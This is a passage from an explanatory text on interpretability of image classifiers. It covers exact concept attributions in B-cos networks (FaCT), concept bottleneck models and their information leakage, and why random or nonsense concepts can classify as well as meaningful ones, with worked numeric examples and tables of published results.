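The second factor depends on the cosine similarity between the input x and the weights. It shrinks the output when the two match poorly, and B controls how much. With B = 2 and x = (3, 4), a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) matches perfectly and outputs 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

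For a given input, the second factor is just a number, so one can multiply it into the weights. The unit with weights (1, 0) then acts like a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 1.8. The same holds for every layer, and multiplying the tables of weights together gives a single table for the whole network:

f(x) = W̃(x) x

The tilde and the x in brackets are a reminder that the weights depend on the picture. A different picture produces a different table.

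Next, FaCT places a sparse autoencoder inside the network. It turns the activations F into concept amounts U = max(0, W F), and a dictionary V turns these into rebuilt activations F̆ = V U. The later layers receive only F̆. Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild is lost to the classifier too, so there is no remainder. Since the later layers are also B-cos layers, they amount to a table of weights for this picture, and the logit of class c is

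logit = W̃(F̆) F̆ = W̃(F̆) V U = Σₖ (weight of concept k × amount of concept k)

If a concept occurs at several places in the picture, its contribution is the sum over those places. The step from concepts to pixels works in the same way, because for a given picture, each concept's amount is a weighted sum of the pixels. This holds because F is a weighted sum of the pixels, the autoencoder has no constants, and max(0, y) multiplies y by 1 if y is positive and by 0 otherwise.

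The two units above are enough for a complete example. The "picture" has two pixels with values 3 and 4, and the activations are F = (5, 1.8). Suppose the autoencoder has two concepts:

yellow = max(0, F₁ − F₂) = 3.2, with direction (1, 0)

wheel = max(0, F₂) = 1.8, with direction (1, 1)

They rebuild the activations exactly, because 3.2 × (1, 0) + 1.8 × (1, 1) = (5, 1.8). If the later layers amount to weights of (2, 1) for this picture, the logit is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1.8 = 11.8. One unit of yellow is worth 2 and one unit of wheel is worth 3, so

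11.8 = 3.2 × 2 (yellow) + 1.8 × 3 (wheel) = 6.4 + 5.4

The first pixel contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to each activation, and the second contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to F₁ alone. Yellow is F₁ − F₂, so the first pixel's contributions cancel and all of the yellow comes from the second pixel. All of the wheel comes from the first pixel.

In a realistic example from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, an early-layer concept for yellow supplies 4.3 percent of the "school bus" logit. They can divide a late concept's activation among earlier concepts in the same way. Curves, for example, supply 2.9 percent of the activation of the wheel concept. Adding percentages from different layers would count some contributions twice, because the wheel's contribution to the logit already includes what the curves contribute through it.

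### What FaCT costs, and how well people understand it

The dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and usually no more than 32 are active at any one place. On ImageNet, with two convolutional networks and a transformer, inserting a dictionary lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos network. It added less than 0.2 milliseconds per picture. The explanations apply to the network with the dictionary in place. This method can't produce exact sums for an ordinary classifier already in use.

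Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduce the C²-score to measure whether a concept stands for similar things in different pictures. It uses DINOv2, a separate vision model, to describe every pixel by a list of numbers. For each picture, it averages these lists, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. It then compares the averages across pictures by cosine similarity and subtracts the result for a random concept. The subtraction matters because random regions score about 0.40 when all the pictures belong to one class, compared with almost zero across all classes. FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37 in a comparison with earlier methods, and the individual channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09.

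In a user study, 38 volunteers looked at the ten pictures that most activated each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels. Their ratings of late-layer concepts also agreed fairly well with the C²-score, with a correlation above 0.7 for 20 of the volunteers.

For some of the concepts, one group of participants saw the pictures with the pixel contributions and another group saw them without. The contributions raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and those of a concept for upward curves by 2.5 points. The published comparison focuses on concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the contributions. Concepts chosen for their low ratings tend to score higher the second time anyway, so half a point may be an overestimate. Participants were asked whether a concept seemed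 to have a clear meaning, and their answers don't show whether they had found the right one.

Deleting concepts tests their importance more directly. When the researchers deleted the concepts with the largest contributions first, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by gradients or by the Sobol indices from CRAFT. The difference was largest at earlier layers. Part of the steep fall came from a few concepts that are active in every picture, but ordering by contribution still worked best when the researchers left those in place. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because there were so many concepts that the researchers had to compute the indices from far fewer samples than CRAFT uses.

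The concepts that are always active are also a problem for explanations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent an average image. Such a concept can account for part of a logit, but it makes little sense to say that the network classified an image as "school bus" because it detected that concept.

### What an exact sum leaves open

FaCT uses addition to calculate how much each concept contributes to the logit, and the concepts' names don't affect the result. For a basketball picture that FaCT misclassified as volleyball, the researchers describe two of the shared concepts as limbs and a person in a sports shirt, while an automatic method that matches concepts with words named them "flexible" and "rugby". Readers would draw different conclusions from the same contributions depending on which names they saw.

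More than one way of dividing an output can add up exactly. The B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4), and dividing this output according to the unit's weights assigns all of it to the first pixel. Dividing it in proportion to the squares of the pixel values gives about 0.65 and 1.15, which also add up to 1.8. FaCT's division is more sensible because it follows the network's calculation step by step, not because its parts add up.

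A contribution also doesn't predict what would happen if the picture changed. In the same example, the second pixel contributes nothing, but if we set it to zero, the input (3, 0) matches the weights perfectly and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The sum doesn't show that the second pixel was lowering the output by making the match worse.

Yellow's 4.3 percent contribution could be enough to decide the label, though it may seem too small for the most striking property of a school bus. The label is the class with the highest logit, so if "minibus" were only 3 percent behind and got nothing from yellow, subtracting yellow's contribution would change the label. Checking this would require comparing yellow's contributions to both logits, as the researchers did for basketball and volleyball, and then removing the yellow.

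The concepts depend partly on how the dictionary was trained. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared dictionaries with different numbers of active concepts and found stability scores of 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one, so many concepts recurred but the sets were not the same. Each dictionary gives its own account of the logit, which is exact for the network that contains that dictionary but doesn't explain why training produced those concepts.

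### Where the chain of reasons ends

There are at least three explanations for why CLIP detected an iPod in the picture of the apple with the note. The pixels that mattered showed ink on paper. CLIP's weights connect the written word and the device to the same output. And CLIP learned from captioned pictures, where a word in the picture is often a good clue to the caption. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that OpenAI, which built CLIP, traced its tendency to be misled by written words to this joint training on text and images.

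The pixels explain only one detection. To find out whether a note would fool the network again, one needs the weights or a series of tests like the one with the printed words. The weights explain how the detection works in general, but an engineer who wants to prevent it in the next model has to know what in the training produced those weights.

Claims about training need their own evidence, and the best comes from changing the training and seeing whether the feature changes. Kim and colleagues did this with the printed captions in their pictures of cabs and cucumbers. The watermark case is less certain because Achtibat and colleagues didn't retrain the network on pictures without watermarks. They did find the marks in the data, which makes the data a very likely cause.

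Some features don't seem to depend on a particular dataset. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every substantial vision model they examined closely, including models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. This is perhaps because curves are useful for recognising almost anything, in which case the visual world and the training method would explain these detectors as much as the data does. Olah and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal, and it covers only a few simple features.

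We can always ask for a further cause, so an explanation doesn't have to trace them all. A witness who says she saw a car must have seen a car, not the word "car" on a sign, but she doesn't have to explain how she learned to recognise cars. Similarly, if we claim that a network chose "school bus" because it detected wheels, we have to trace the detection to the pixels and show that they belong to wheels. We need the training data only if we also want to explain why the network learned to use wheels.

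## Birds: networks built to decide from annotated concepts

In the cases so far, researchers identified and named a network's features after training it. They can also choose the concepts in advance and train a network to detect them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the image's label from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern networks and tested it on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

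### Two predictors in a row

Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network and resize one layer so that it has exactly one activation per concept. The part before that layer is the concept predictor h, and the part after it is the label predictor g:

ĉ = h(x), ŷ = g(ĉ)

The invented bird classifier, which adds 2 for a red head and 1 for a long beak, has this form.

The bird photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species in which online workers had marked attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues used 112 of these attributes. Because the marks were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were marked as having black wings, every crow picture was given that label, even one that showed only the head. The 36,369 X-rays came with ten concepts that radiologists had graded in each picture, such as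 bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The network had to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

The design assumes that the label y is independent of the picture x once the true concepts c are known:

P(y | x, c) = P(y | c)

A birdwatcher who hears all 112 attributes over the phone should then be able to name the species as well as one who sees the photograph. If the assumption fails, a network that uses only the concepts must make mistakes that an ordinary network could avoid.

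There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, h learns to predict the annotated concepts from pictures, and g learns to predict labels from the annotated concepts, so the parts first work together when the model is in use. In sequential training, h learns first and g then learns from h's predictions, which lets it adapt to h's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

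label loss + λ × concept loss

With a small λ, the network can give up some accuracy on the concepts if that improves the label. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knees. These are their results on new pictures:

| Training | Species correct | Bird concepts correct | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
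| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network's concept figure comes from linear detectors that the researchers trained on its activations afterwards. The bottleneck models were 2 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on birds and no worse on knees. The sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of them.

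The bottleneck also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted pictures of each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the test pictures, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 percent. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to many species, so in training it appeared on many backgrounds.

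### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and use g to compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted values with annotated ones. On the knees, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts. These results are optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same attributes.

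Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran a stricter check on 25 of the bird species, using the original marks for each photograph. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 percent, though this result comes from a single training run.

A correction changes a value inside the network, whereas the edits to faces change the picture. A correction therefore tests how g uses the value, but not what made h produce it.

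The output is a function of the listed concepts by construction, so there is no remainder to account for, as there was with motorbikes and police vans, and completeness seems guaranteed. For the birds, g is a single weighted sum that anyone can inspect. The 97 percent accuracy on the concepts also seems to ensure that they are named correctly.

However, the numbers g receives may not match the concept names the user reads. One of Koh and colleagues' results hinted at this. In a joint knee model they trained with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse.

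### Odd or even

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested a bottleneck model with two concepts that were useless for its task. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The pictures included no fours or fives, so the true answer to both was always no. Half of the digits were odd, so a label predictor given only these answers would be right 50 percent of the time, but the model was right 69 percent of the time.

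The training was sequential, so h had not learned anything about parity. But h outputs a probability, which depends on how much a picture looks like a 4. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a value of 0.04 where the 0 gets 0.001. Both values mean that the picture is not a 4, but g can learn that 0.04 tends to go with odd digits. Researchers use the term leakage when the predicted value of a concept carries information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present.

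Mahinpei and colleagues found that the values for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the pictures' positions along the direction in which they varied most. That position alone predicted parity with 86 percent accuracy.

In another of their examples, which used artificial data, predicted concepts were more useful than true ones for predicting the label. A label predictor that received the true concepts was right 74.5 percent of the time. The concept predictor got only 87.0 percent of the concepts right, yet a label predictor trained on its raw outputs was right 95.9 percent of the time. Without a bottleneck, the accuracy was 99.3 percent. The concept layer had passed on most of the original data in a slightly distorted form.

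Joint training also leaks information, especially when a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to decide whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but supplied concepts for only two of the numbers. If those two have the same sign, which happens half the time, they settle the answer. Otherwise a model can only guess, so the two concepts alone allow at most 75 percent accuracy. The joint model exceeded 90 percent because it had stored information about the third number in the values for the other two.

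*GlanceNets* (2022) uses a version of the digit experiment as a standard check and counts any accuracy above 50 percent as leakage. The digits show that even with sequential training, g can exploit extra information that h wasn't trained to supply. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the label can't influence how the model learns the concepts, and reports 73.75 percent accuracy on the birds.

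### A message in the second decimal place

Take two invented species, A and B, that both have red heads. A network outputs 0.62 for "red head" on every picture of species A and 0.58 on every picture of species B. Anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, so its accuracy on this concept is 100 percent. The label predictor computes

logit for A over B = 200 × (red head − 0.60)

which is 4 for the first species and −4 for the second. The probability of A is then 98 percent for one and 2 percent for the other. The network tells the two species apart almost perfectly by a feature they share, and the explanation in both cases is "red head".

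If an expert looks at a picture of species B, agrees with the network that the head is red, and sets the value to 1, the logit becomes 200 × 0.4 = 80. The label then changes from B, which was correct, to A.

Confident values can carry such messages too. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass concept logits to g instead of probabilities. On the logit scale, 0.99 and 0.97 differ by 1.1, while 0.62 and 0.58 differ by only 0.17. Eight concepts would be enough to identify any of the 200 species if each had two distinguishable values that both meant yes, since these would allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

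### What accurate concepts leave open

Concept accuracy checks only whether each value falls on the correct side of a threshold. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that differed only in λ, using images of artificial 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that predictor.

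The majority vote makes high concept accuracy on the birds even less informative. Since all pictures of a species share one list of attributes, a network that recognises the species can output that list and score 100 percent without examining the beak or wings. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these lists agree with the marks for individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. They argue that a model can score well above this only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

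That is slightly too strong, because a single online worker marked each photograph, and some of the disagreement must come from workers' mistakes. But counting only the marks the workers were most certain of raised the agreement to just 84 percent.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from each photograph's annotated attributes. The best was right 37.5 percent of the time, about half as often as common bottleneck models. The researchers don't treat this as an upper limit, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph can show gradations that a yes-or-no label can't express. Still, the gap is large, and one possible explanation is that the bottleneck models use more than the attributes.

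### When a concept becomes a vector

Concept embedding models, a popular successor to the original design, give each concept more room. As Parisini and colleagues describe, the network computes two vectors from the picture for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

vector passed to g = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

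If p is 0.9 and the vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the label predictor receives (1.8, 1.2). Another picture with the same probability can have different vectors. A user who corrects the concept sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors but doesn't change its values. Training includes such corrections at random, so the network learns to respond to them.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the decision passes through the probabilities that a user can see. On the birds, a concept embedding model trained on individual marks named the species correctly 67.5 percent of the time. A new linear classifier reached 52.2 percent when given only the model's concept probabilities, and 38.8 percent when given only yes-or-no answers. It reached 68.6 percent with the full vectors, so the use of a linear classifier doesn't explain the weaker results. For this kind of network, the list of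 concepts is incomplete because its values don't determine the output.

### Reading the wing from the head

A concept can also be misnamed because the network takes its evidence from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues review earlier tests of this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) presented heat maps in which concepts such as wing pattern drew on the whole bird. Huang and colleagues later checked whether such maps peaked near the correct body part, and most concepts failed with all eight types of network they tried. When Raman and colleagues covered either the relevant part of the bird or an irrelevant one, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

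Heat maps can themselves be unreliable, so Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept's value from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which makes the location certain. When they trained it on the majority-vote lists, 80 percent of the head concepts had their strongest patch near the head, but only 18 percent of the body concepts had theirs near the body. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines the whole list, so the model had learned to predict wing and tail concepts from the head. Training on the marks for individual photographs brought the figures closer together, at 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body. The figures for tails and legs remained low, at 8 and 4 percent.

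They confirmed this by blurring body parts. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the local model's concept values by 0.755 on average, and blurring other parts lowered them by 0.135. In a concept embedding model, the concept probabilities hardly changed. Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered that concept's probability by 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random place, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases.

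Restricting the network to small patches also shows how much information about the species comes from elsewhere in the picture. When the network could use the whole image, a linear classifier identified the species from the concept values 72 percent of the time. This fell to 43 percent with 33-pixel patches, 32 percent with 17-pixel patches and 16 percent with 9-pixel patches. Reduced leakage does not explain the whole drop, because smaller patches also made the concept predictions less accurate, from 96 percent down to 76. The effect of joint training is clearer. In the model with 33-pixel patches, it raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent even though concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

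### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y in bits, and the mutual information I(a, b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Concept-task leakage compares what the predicted and true values of concept i reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

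If species A and B are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. Both have red heads, so the true concept provides 0 bits of information about the species. The values 0.62 and 0.58 distinguish the two species completely, which provides 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum.

Inter-concept leakage compares what two concepts reveal about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

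This score is positive if red heads and long beaks occur independently among birds but their predicted values rise and fall together. The researchers average each measure over all concepts or all pairs of concepts.

Across eight datasets, concept-task leakage correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy a model lost when it received the true concepts. On the bird data, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for an earlier measure. But an average over single concepts can miss information that is present only in several concepts together. The scores also measure the information in the concept values, and g may not use all of it.

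Skirzyński and colleagues published both scores for four designs in 2026. The task was to sort pictures of invented robots into two types by their body parts. The concept list deliberately covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Besides the two designs already described, they tested ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, and ECBM, which learns to detect concepts and predict labels together.

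They also ran a simple and revealing test of use. They "corrected" the models with the models' own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes no answer, so it should not affect a model that relies only on the answers. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they corrected:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Own answers | True answers |
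|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run on small artificial pictures, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. ECBM's score is nearly zero because, until someone corrects it, the model predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the label depends on the concepts. By contrast, the plain bottleneck's values contained some extra information about the label, but its label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no answers and apparently made no use of it.

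### Why there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The objective rewards the network for making each concept recoverable from its representation, but doesn't penalise it for storing other information there. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the whole picture and still satisfy the objective. In statistical terms, such a representation is sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

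They argue that this also undermines corrections. Setting a concept to "present" requires knowing which internal value stands for "present", but no single value does if the value also depends on other things in the picture. The obvious choice, a probability of exactly 1, corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of the logits seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent", which works in practice but is arbitrary.

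Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on any part of the representation that the concept doesn't determine. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the value and its target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On the logit scale, the values for species A and B are 0.49 and 0.32. With that much noise, a guess at the species from one such value would be right only about 53 percent of the time, and the penalty discourages the network from moving the values further apart. A correction then has a clear meaning, because 3 stands for "present" in every picture.

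Rounding each value to yes or no is simpler. It removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.58, and Parisini and colleagues consider such models free of leakage by construction if the concepts are also learned separately from the label. But rounded answers can still leak information about the species. If a detector outputs "red head" for every robin, including those that face away from the camera, its answers reveal more about the species than the visible heads do. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the species from the outputs of a bottleneck model that had been trained on the majority-vote lists, and found that rounding those outputs lowered its accuracy only from 69.0 to 68.5 percent.

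Accuracy can fall sharply when rounding does remove information. On one artificial dataset in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded values averaged 86 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for those with yes-or-no values.

Another option is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed activations that can carry whatever the concepts leave out. This is meant to keep that extra information out of the named values. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues added one such activation for the missing concept, but it didn't reliably learn that concept, and the named values still leaked. Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry the concept a user is trying to correct. Making the concepts uncorrelated doesn't prevent leakage either, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in more complicated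 ways.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the field should stop trying to eliminate leakage. In most real tasks, nobody can list and annotate every concept that matters. If "scales" is not on the list, for example, a model without leakage will misclassify reptiles, and few people will use it. The missing information has to reach the label predictor somehow, so the sensible aim is to control where it goes.

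He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must consist of a part that a correction changes and a residual R that it leaves alone. The first condition is that the residuals supply what the concepts C lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Once we know the concepts, the residuals add about as much information about the label as the whole picture would. The second is that the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. The model must then make good use of correct concepts and put only the remaining information in the residuals.

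His main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck and responded better to corrections. The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two separately trained copies of the independent bottleneck shared (4.45). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.01.

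This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections, and it refutes the claim that leaky models are always worse to work with. But Skirzyński and colleagues' results on robots suggest a limit. The concept embedding model's vectors contained information about foot shapes missing from the concept list, since a classifier trained on robots with those shapes could recover it with 99 percent accuracy. However, the model's own label predictor had not been trained on such robots and made little use of the information. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model did no better than an ordinary network.

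Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaky model explains its predictions only partially, but he argues that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. This confuses two kinds of completeness. A list without "scales" describes reptiles incompletely, but if a model without leakage uses only the listed concepts, they fully account for its output, including its mistakes. The leaky model identifies the animal correctly more often, but its listed concepts account for less of what it computed.

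The gain of 25.7 percentage points means that in at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the independent one was wrong. The unnamed activations are most likely to have been decisive in those photographs, and an explanation that lists only the 22 concepts would omit these activations.

Many small weights can together add more to the logit than a few large ones, so the similar weights don't settle this. If five concepts with a weight of 2 are present, they add 10 to the logit. If 500 unnamed activations each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1, they add 50, although none of their weights would be among the five largest.

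Partial explanations can still be useful, as Espinosa Zarlenga says, provided that the user can see how partial they are. In his model, g is a weighted sum, so the side channel's contribution is easy to compute. An explanation could then read "Black-billed cuckoo: 10 from the listed concepts, 50 from features without names", which would show the user that the decision was not mainly due to the beak.

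## Random concepts that classify as well as meaningful ones

Koh and colleagues could build their bird models because online workers had already labeled the attributes in thousands of photographs. Most collections have no such labels, so around 2022 researchers began using other AI models to supply the concepts. The resulting bottlenecks were often nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Bottlenecks with meaningless concepts can be almost as accurate, though researchers commonly took this accuracy as a sign that the concepts were good.

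### Concepts written by a language model

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write 500 sentences about each class, such as what an axolotl looks like. They cut the sentences into short phrases, removed the class names, and kept about 50 varied phrases per class that distinguished it from the other classes. CLIP scored how well each phrase matched an image, and each class's logit was a weighted sum of these scores.

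LaBo's accuracy averaged 85.7 percent across 11 image datasets, compared with 87.4 percent for a classifier trained directly on CLIP's activations. With only one training image per class, LaBo was more accurate, at 63.4 percent compared with 51.7 percent. This advantage suggests GPT-3's descriptions contained useful information, because LaBo starts by giving each class higher weights on the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it.

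The phrases were much less reliable as names. When people looked at the ten pictures that CLIP matched best to a phrase, they thought the phrase applied to only 14 percent of them on average, though the low resolution of the pictures in some collections made this harder to judge.

Two other designs from the same period work with networks other than CLIP. Post-hoc bottlenecks leave a trained network unchanged and compute concept scores from its activations. They can use directions learned from a separate labelled dataset such as Broden, much as TCAV does. Label-free bottlenecks learn to reproduce CLIP's scores on the task's own images (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*).

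### Random words and random numbers

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 concepts, the random phrases classified the birds as accurately as the descriptions, but with 64, the random phrases' accuracy dropped sharply.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, went further and used as concepts strings such as "hboxpfschan", as well as terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. On 100 ImageNet classes, bottlenecks with either set were more than 85 percent accurate, compared with 91.3 percent for a classifier without a bottleneck.

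CLIP turns any text into a direction, so nonsense words give more or less arbitrary directions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) filled the concept layer with random numbers instead of directions from words. They tested this on images of birds, on the artificial shapes of Elements, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc, label-free and similar bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

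### Why random directions are enough

Suppose a network's last layer computes a logit w · a + b from d activations a. A random concept is the dot product of a with a random direction r. If the label predictor gives k such concepts the weights u₁ to u_k, it computes

u₁(r₁ · a) + … + u_k(r_k · a) + b = (u₁r₁ + … + u_k r_k) · a + b

It reproduces the original logit exactly if the combination in brackets equals w. With d random directions, suitable weights almost certainly exist.

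For example, if the activations are (3, 4), the original weights are (2, 1) and b is zero, the logit is 10. We draw two directions at random, get (1, 1) and (1, −1), and call them "red crown" and "webbed feet". Their values are 7 and −1. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the logit is again 10.5 − 0.5 = 10. In the explanation, the red crown would contribute 10.5 to the logit, although we assigned that name arbitrarily.

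Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer concepts. They proved that the average squared error of the best reproduction is

error ≤ λ × (1 − k/d) × |w|² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where |w| is the length of w and λ is the largest variance of the activations along any direction. The factor 1 − k/d appears because the label predictor can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the k random directions. That space has no preferred orientation, so on average it contains a share k/d of the squared length of w. The rest is lost, and λ limits how much the loss can change the logit.

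CLIP's representation in LaBo has 768 dimensions. With k = 384 random concepts, the factor is 1 − 384/768 = 0.5. If λ is 1 and |w|² is 4, the bound falls from 4 with no concepts to 2, so the typical error in the logit is at most 1.4. With 768 concepts, the error is zero. LaBo's default settings give 10,000 concepts for the 200 bird species. The theorem doesn't cover LaBo exactly, because LaBo allows only positive weights, but with 13 times as many concepts as dimensions, the list can hardly filter out much information.

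### Rebuilding the activations

The bound is loose when activations vary mainly along a few directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which all activations lie in a flat space of m dimensions. Each activation is then a = Uz, where z contains only m numbers. The concepts are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix with K rows and σ is an invertible function, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

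A label predictor can recover everything from these concepts. It undoes σ, which leaves K equations for the m unknown numbers in z. If K is at least m, the equations almost certainly have a single solution. From z it rebuilds the activations and applies the original last layer W:

prediction = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c))

The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which solves the equations, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.

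If a layer has three activations and the third always equals the sum of the other two, then m is 2. In this layer, a concept with the direction (1, 2, −1) always equals the second activation, and a concept with the direction (2, −1, 1) always equals three times the first. For the activations (3, 4, 7), these concepts have the values 4 and 9. The label predictor can therefore recover the first activation as 9/3 = 3, the second as 4, and the third as 3 + 4 = 7.

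If the 768 activations varied along only 50 directions, 50 random concepts could reproduce every prediction. But the factor 1 − k/d is still 0.93 at k = 50, so the earlier bound would suggest that almost everything had been lost.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, and a label predictor that only computes weighted sums can't fully undo the curvature. But Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild real activations from random concepts. As they added concepts, its error fell steadily and classification accuracy rose. This supports their explanation for real networks, even if the reconstruction is only approximate.

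### Replacing the label predictor with the true rule

Since meaningless concepts can match the accuracy of meaningful ones, high accuracy is no evidence that a bottleneck's concepts match their names. But this doesn't show that any particular trained bottleneck's concepts are meaningless, or that its label predictor rebuilds the activations, which can only be determined by examining that bottleneck.

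Random concepts succeed because the label predictor learns to make use of them. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore replaced it with a fixed rule that is correct for true concepts. Each picture showed one object from Elements, and the 36 classes were combinations such as "red striped square", so the rule was known. The table shows how the result depends on where the concept predictor's training labels came from:

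| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained label predictor | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, a newer vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
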